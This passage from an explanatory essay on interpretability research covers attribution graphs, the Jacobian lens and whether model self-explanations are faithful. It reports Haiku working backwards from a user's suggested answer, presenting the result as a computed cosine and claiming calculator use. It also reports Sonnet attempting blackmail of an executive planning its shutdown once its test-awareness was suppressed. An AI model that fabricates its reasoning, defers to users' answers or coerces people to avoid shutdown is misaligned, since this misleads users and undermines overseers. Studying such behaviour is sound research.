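Lindsey and colleagues checked this by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento". This resembles activation patching but exchanges one concept instead of a whole hidden state. The technique holds part of the computation fixed, which guarantees that some of the effects on other features agree with the graph. The researchers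 therefore give most weight to changes in the output.

### The stated sum and the traced sum

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a process very similar to the second procedure above. One path in the graph combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another combines a final 6 and a final 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, these two results give 95.

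When the features for the final 6 were suppressed, the model answered 98. This was still roughly the right size, but its last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths are therefore fairly separate, as the graph predicts, but the graph does not predict every wrong answer.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, but learned to add by a separate method that nobody had described to it.

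No deletion test would have exposed this mismatch, because Haiku's account correctly implies that all four digits matter. The account is wrong about the procedure, although the graph is too incomplete to rule out that the model does some carrying that the features don't capture.

The graph also shows that the model reuses the procedure. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Scores for one prompt at a time could not have shown that the model uses the same feature in a reference list and a sum.

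Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. Ameisen and colleagues cite a study by Nikankin and colleagues that found a "bag of heuristics" in individual neurons, which agrees well with their own account. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and found something more like a set of clocks, each tracking the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as essentially a version of these clocks, but some important ones, such as a feature for sums beginning with 9, don't fit that description. The description of a model's internal computation therefore depends partly on the units the researchers chose.

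### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user gives Haiku a problem that requires multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and says they got 4 by hand. Haiku's reasoning gives the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. In the graph, 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so the model appears to have divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine.

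Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" in the original model moved its response away from 0.8. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.76, which rounds to 0.8, so a rough check of the model's answer would not have revealed where it came from.

The researchers also varied the suggested answer, and the reasoning consistently ended at the number the user proposed. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 64, Haiku always got 8 and reached the correct final answer despite the suggestions. Like the hint experiments in the previous section, this test changes only the prompt, so it needs no access to the model's internals. Someone who suspected the model of working backwards could also check whether a suggestion of 3 produces a cosine of 0.6. The graph is more useful for raising that suspicion, although here the researchers already had a clear guess of what they would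 find.

When the user suggested no answer, Haiku's reasoning described using a calculator, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news article about the research. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues do not conclude that there was none, because the model may have done some of the work in parts that the features don't capture.

### What the graphs leave out

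Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The biggest gap is in explaining attention. The method fixes the attention weights, so it traces what information moved between tokens but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes the second "Sally" to the first but omits that the model attended to the first because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, a graph for the library prompt might trace "six" back to the "six" in the Friday notice without showing why the model used that notice rather than Thursday's. Users asking questions about documents often want that choice explained.

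Error terms leave another gap in the graphs. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led Haiku to refuse.

The replacement model's features may also compute the right values in a different way from the original model. The replacement has to match the original at every layer, which is much stricter than matching only its final answers, but it can still have the same problem as the two adding programs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction),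 but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching off the first feature in the original model. The graph is therefore accurate enough to suggest mechanisms, but each one still has to be checked separately.

The checks can also be hard to interpret, because researchers often suppress a feature by setting it to the negative of its normal value, which training never produces. If the output changes, the feature may have mattered, or the model may handle unfamiliar internal states badly, just as it may handle prompts with missing words badly. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that measures of a circuit's faithfulness can change greatly with seemingly minor details of how researchers remove components.

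The method has become easier to test outside Anthropic. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released software for finding feature circuits, which people can also use through the website Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations, published replications and extensions of the graphs on the same site. Training the features still takes a lot of computation, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor for an open model with 9 billion parameters.

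### Internal states that a model can put into words

More recent work at Anthropic is directly relevant to self-explanation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model could mention, whether or not it does. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which works without a replacement model.

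The lens measures how a small change to a state at one layer would change the final layer's state at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$, and then by the weights that normally turn the final state into logits, ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the state tends to make the model write it, now or later. Averaging over prompts helps separate this general tendency from how the model uses the state in a particular prompt.

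For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider component for the ant component changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5.

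The components that the lens finds are a small part of the model's activity, but they strongly affect what it reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its internal representation of a concept into the part the lens captures, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most probable responses in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

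Much of the model's processing does not depend on these components. In one experiment, researchers replaced the "Spanish" component with the "French" one while the model read a passage in Spanish. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

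The most informative case for self-explanation concerns line lengths. Given a passage with regular line breaks, the model continued it with breaks in about the right places. No numbers appeared in the lens as it did this, and an exchange meant to turn counts in the forties into counts in the sixties had no effect on the breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, however, numbers did appear in the lens, and it answered 46. The same exchange then changed its answer to 65.

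So asking about the line length brought that number into this verbalizable part of the model, where it had played no role while the model was breaking the lines. If someone asked the model why it had started a new line, it might correctly answer that the lines are about 46 characters long. That answer would describe the text accurately and be a good guide to where the next break will come, but it would not describe the state that produced the new line.

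These results are evidence that a model's statements about itself can sometimes draw on its internal states. When the researchers inserted the component for "lightning" while the model read a question about whether it could detect an implanted thought, it usually reported lightning. This kind of access might also account for some of the small advantage that models' own explanations had over other models' explanations in the experiments by Mayne, Kang and colleagues. But naming one concept on request is far easier than giving the reasons for an answer, and a model that can report a concept may not use it when writing an explanation.

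Removing the strongest components hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses the written steps to hold intermediate results that it would otherwise have to keep in its internal state.

The boundary between what the model can and can't put into words isn't as clear as a short summary suggests. Removing these components lowered Sonnet 4.5's score on TriviaQA quiz questions to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, even though Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve them. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the researchers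 revised their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions. In *J-Space*, a Hugging Face post, an outside author reproduces a small example on an open model and warns that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

### More faithful, or an answer to a different question?

One view is that explanations of a model's internal computation are more faithful than scores on parts of the prompt. Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness as accuracy about the model's actual reasoning process. By that definition, an explanation that can't distinguish between two ways of adding numbers leaves out the process it was supposed to describe.

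An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this view. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said the situation was a test. When the researchers removed components for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason it had not attempted blackmail, though not the main one. Input attribution could at best have scored the details that suggested a test, because the prompt contained no explicit statement that it was one.

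The other view is that internal accounts address a different question. A visitor who wants to know whether "At six" came from the Friday notice wants to know what the model would have written without the notice. Deleting the notice and rerunning the same model is a more direct test of this than a feature graph, which relies on a replacement model that may work differently and holds attention fixed. The graph may therefore be the less faithful explanation.

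The second view is more useful for choosing a method because it makes faithfulness depend on what an explanation claims. For 36 + 59, one explanation might claim that the answer depended on all four digits, and another that the model estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Questions about processing also matter to non-specialists. For example, a company that wants to know whether a model will still add correctly with six-digit numbers needs to know how the model adds, and it can't learn that by testing which digits matter in 36 + 59.
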